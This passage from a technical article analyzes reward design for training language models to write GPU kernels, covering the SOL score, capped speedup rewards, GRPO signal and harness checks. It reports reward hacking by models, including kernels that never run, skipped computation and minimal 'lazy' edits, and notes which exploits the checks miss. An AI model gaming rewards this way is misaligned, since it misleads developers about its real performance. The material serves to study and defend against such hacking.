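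The SOL score from *SOL-ExecBench* is bounded but keeps rising for as long as a kernel can still improve. SOL stands for "speed of light", an engineers' term for the fastest that the hardware could possibly do the job. If T is the kernel's running time, B the baseline's and L the estimated hardware limit, then

SOL score = (B − L) ÷ ((T − L) + (B − L))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1, and a very slow one scores close to 0. Suppose the baseline takes 2 milliseconds and the limit is 1 millisecond. A kernel that takes 1.5 milliseconds scores 0.67. Shortening the time from 2.0 to 1.9 milliseconds adds 0.026 to the score, while shortening it from 1.2 to 1.1 adds 0.076. Improvements near the limit, which are usually the hardest, therefore raise the score most, but timing errors there also distort it most.

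The speedup ratio is a poor guide to how much faster a kernel could still get. Across all the benchmark's test cases, speedup over PyTorch was almost unrelated to distance from the hardware limit, with a correlation of 0.10. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

The developers designed the SOL score as a benchmark metric, not as a training reward. Training on it would require an estimated limit for every task, and it wouldn't restore the tie between an exploit and an honest kernel. In the example, an exploit measured at exactly 1 millisecond would score 1, while the honest kernel, which takes 1.5 milliseconds, would score 0.67.

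### Lazy optimization

A model can also make only very small improvements, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimization. In one of their examples, the model wrote a kernel only for a simple summation within a sequence of operations and left the rest to PyTorch. Its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time, so even an infinitely fast version would have made no noticeable difference. In a better solution, the model merged most of the operations into its own kernels, which accounted for 86.15% of the GPU time.

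A lazy kernel is correct and roughly as fast as PyTorch, so it can pass a low speed threshold but tends to fail a higher one. AutoTriton, whose reward ignored speed, shows this pattern. On the tasks with short sequences of operations, 30.6% of its kernels were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

Capped speed rewards have this problem too. When Liu and colleagues trained with their capped ratio, the share of kernels at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share above 1.2x levelled off after about 100 steps. The cap can't explain this, because it only takes effect at 3x. A more likely cause is that a small change is safer than an ambitious one. Suppose a trivial change leaves the speed at 1x and works 90% of the time, while a full rewrite would reach 1.5x but fails more often. Under a pass/fail reward, the rewrite has the higher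 expected score only if it works more than 90% of the time. That threshold falls to 72% under the capped ratio, and to 45% under milestones if 1.5x is enough for the top level.

Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training, so they discarded samples to which their training and text-generation software assigned different probabilities. This made training steadier but did not raise the ceiling at 1.2x. They then added a third term to every correct kernel's reward: the share of total GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. They also discarded all samples in which this share was below 30%, and some of those between 30% and 40%. With both changes, considerably more kernels exceeded 1.2x. In the final results, 20.0% of the kernels from their 8-billion-parameter model exceeded 1.2x, compared with 5.6% before reinforcement learning.

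The new term can reward slowness, because a slow kernel also takes up a large share of the GPU time. A lazy kernel at 1x with a share near zero scores about 2, while a kernel that does everything itself at half of PyTorch's speed scores 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the kernel that makes the program twice as slow gets the higher reward. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term will dominate because the share can't exceed 1, but here the difference in share outweighs the difference in speedup. Favoring complete kernels this way may be useful early in training, when the model is still learning to write them, but it is another gap between the reward and the goal.

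### Groups with nothing to compare

A pass/fail reward has the tightest bound of all and often gives GRPO no signal, because every answer in a group gets the same score. If each answer passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers has identical scores is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

*AMDKernelVault* applies this to groups of eight kernels from a model that writes a correct kernel 6% of the time. All eight will almost never pass, and the chance that all eight fail is 0.94⁸, or about 61% (the paper gives 60.6%). More than half of the computation used to write and test kernels would then contribute nothing to the update.

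Learning under these conditions would be slow and take a lot of compute, but it would still be possible, so the paper goes too far in concluding that the model cannot learn. In a batch of 64 tasks, the size used for the paper's Triton training, about 25 groups would still contain at least one success. Doubling the group size to 16 would reduce the share of uninformative groups to 37%.

Adding a speed term doesn't help with these groups, because a kernel that fails the correctness check gets no speed reward. *AMDKernelVault* addresses this by giving a reward of 0.4 for code that compiles, which distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. It reports that this raised the usable part of the training signal from almost nothing to about 44%.

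A speed reward is more useful when most kernels are already correct. If 94% pass, a pass/fail reward again leaves about 61% of groups of eight without a signal, whereas a speed reward can still rank the kernels. Milestones lose this benefit once the model has mastered them. If 95% of its kernels reach the top level, all eight will reach it in 66% of groups. Developers can then raise the targets, much as *SOL-ExecBench* plans to replace its baselines when faster kernels appear.

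### Checks on the run itself

Bounding the reward still leaves an incentive to use exploits. Under every bounded reward in the table, the 18x exploit gets the highest score available, so the harness still needs to detect it.

Liu and colleagues tested how much such detection matters in training that already had a cap. Some of the programs their model wrote contained a Triton kernel but never ran it. One also skipped the real computation in PyTorch's default mode, which inflated its measured speedup. AutoTriton's developers had tried to prevent fake kernels by giving no reward to code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel, but a program can include the marker and never call the kernel. Liu and colleagues' rejection rule instead checks which kernels ran on the GPU.

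Without this check, training stalled after about 50 steps, even with the 3x cap. The cap limited what a fake kernel could score, but the model still produced fake kernels instead of learning to write real ones. The evaluation applied the check to both versions of the model, so fake kernels couldn't inflate either result.

During training of their 14-billion-parameter model, which used the check, the share of hacked kernels fell from about 20% to about 3% on tasks with short sequences of operations. The check only looks for programs that run no Triton kernel, so it wouldn't catch hidden streams or stored results. It also accepts the lazy kernel that handles 0.014% of the work, because that kernel does run, so the reward based on GPU time was needed to discourage it.

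*CUDA Agent* combined its milestones with other protections. The agent couldn't edit the scripts that tested and timed its code, and its programs couldn't fall back on PyTorch's ready-made functions. The developers also excluded training tasks whose outputs were the same or nearly the same for different inputs, which removed some of the easiest chances to return a stored answer.

### Using a physical limit as an alarm

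A hardware limit can reveal some exploits that a cap would simply reward. The estimate in *SOL-ExecBench* is

limit = max(operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved ÷ peak memory bandwidth)

A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, but it can't finish before the slower of the two is done. The task with the 0.06-millisecond limit multiplies two matrices and adds a third. It needs about 54 billion arithmetic operations and must move about 126 megabytes of data. Moving the data takes at least 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit.

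Dividing the baseline's time by the limit gives the largest speedup physically possible for the task. With a 2-millisecond baseline and a 1-millisecond limit, no program that does all the work can exceed 2x. An exploit with a measured speedup of 18x, or a time of 0.11 milliseconds, would get the full reward under a 3x cap. The SOL formula by itself would be even worse, because it is designed only for times at or above the limit and would give this exploit a score of 9. The developers therefore inspect kernels with measured times below the limit instead of scoring them, and also recheck the estimated limit.

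Whether an exploit sets off the alarm depends on how inefficient the baseline is. If the baseline takes 20 milliseconds and the limit is still 1 millisecond, the 18x exploit has a measured time of 1.11 milliseconds. That is physically possible, so the alarm doesn't go off and the exploit scores 0.99. A legitimate 1.5x kernel on the same task would score 0.61.

A team that wants to use this alarm also has to save the original running times. If its records contain only the capped rewards, an 18x exploit and a legitimate 3x kernel both appear as 4.

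The check can also flag legitimate kernels. The estimate uses the shapes of the inputs but not their values, so it can miss shortcuts that the values make possible. For the diagonal-matrix task, the estimated limit could include all the multiplications by zero, and a kernel that skips them might legitimately run faster than that limit. Automatically scoring such kernels zero would penalize the kind of discovery that the speed reward is supposed to encourage, so someone has to look at the code first.
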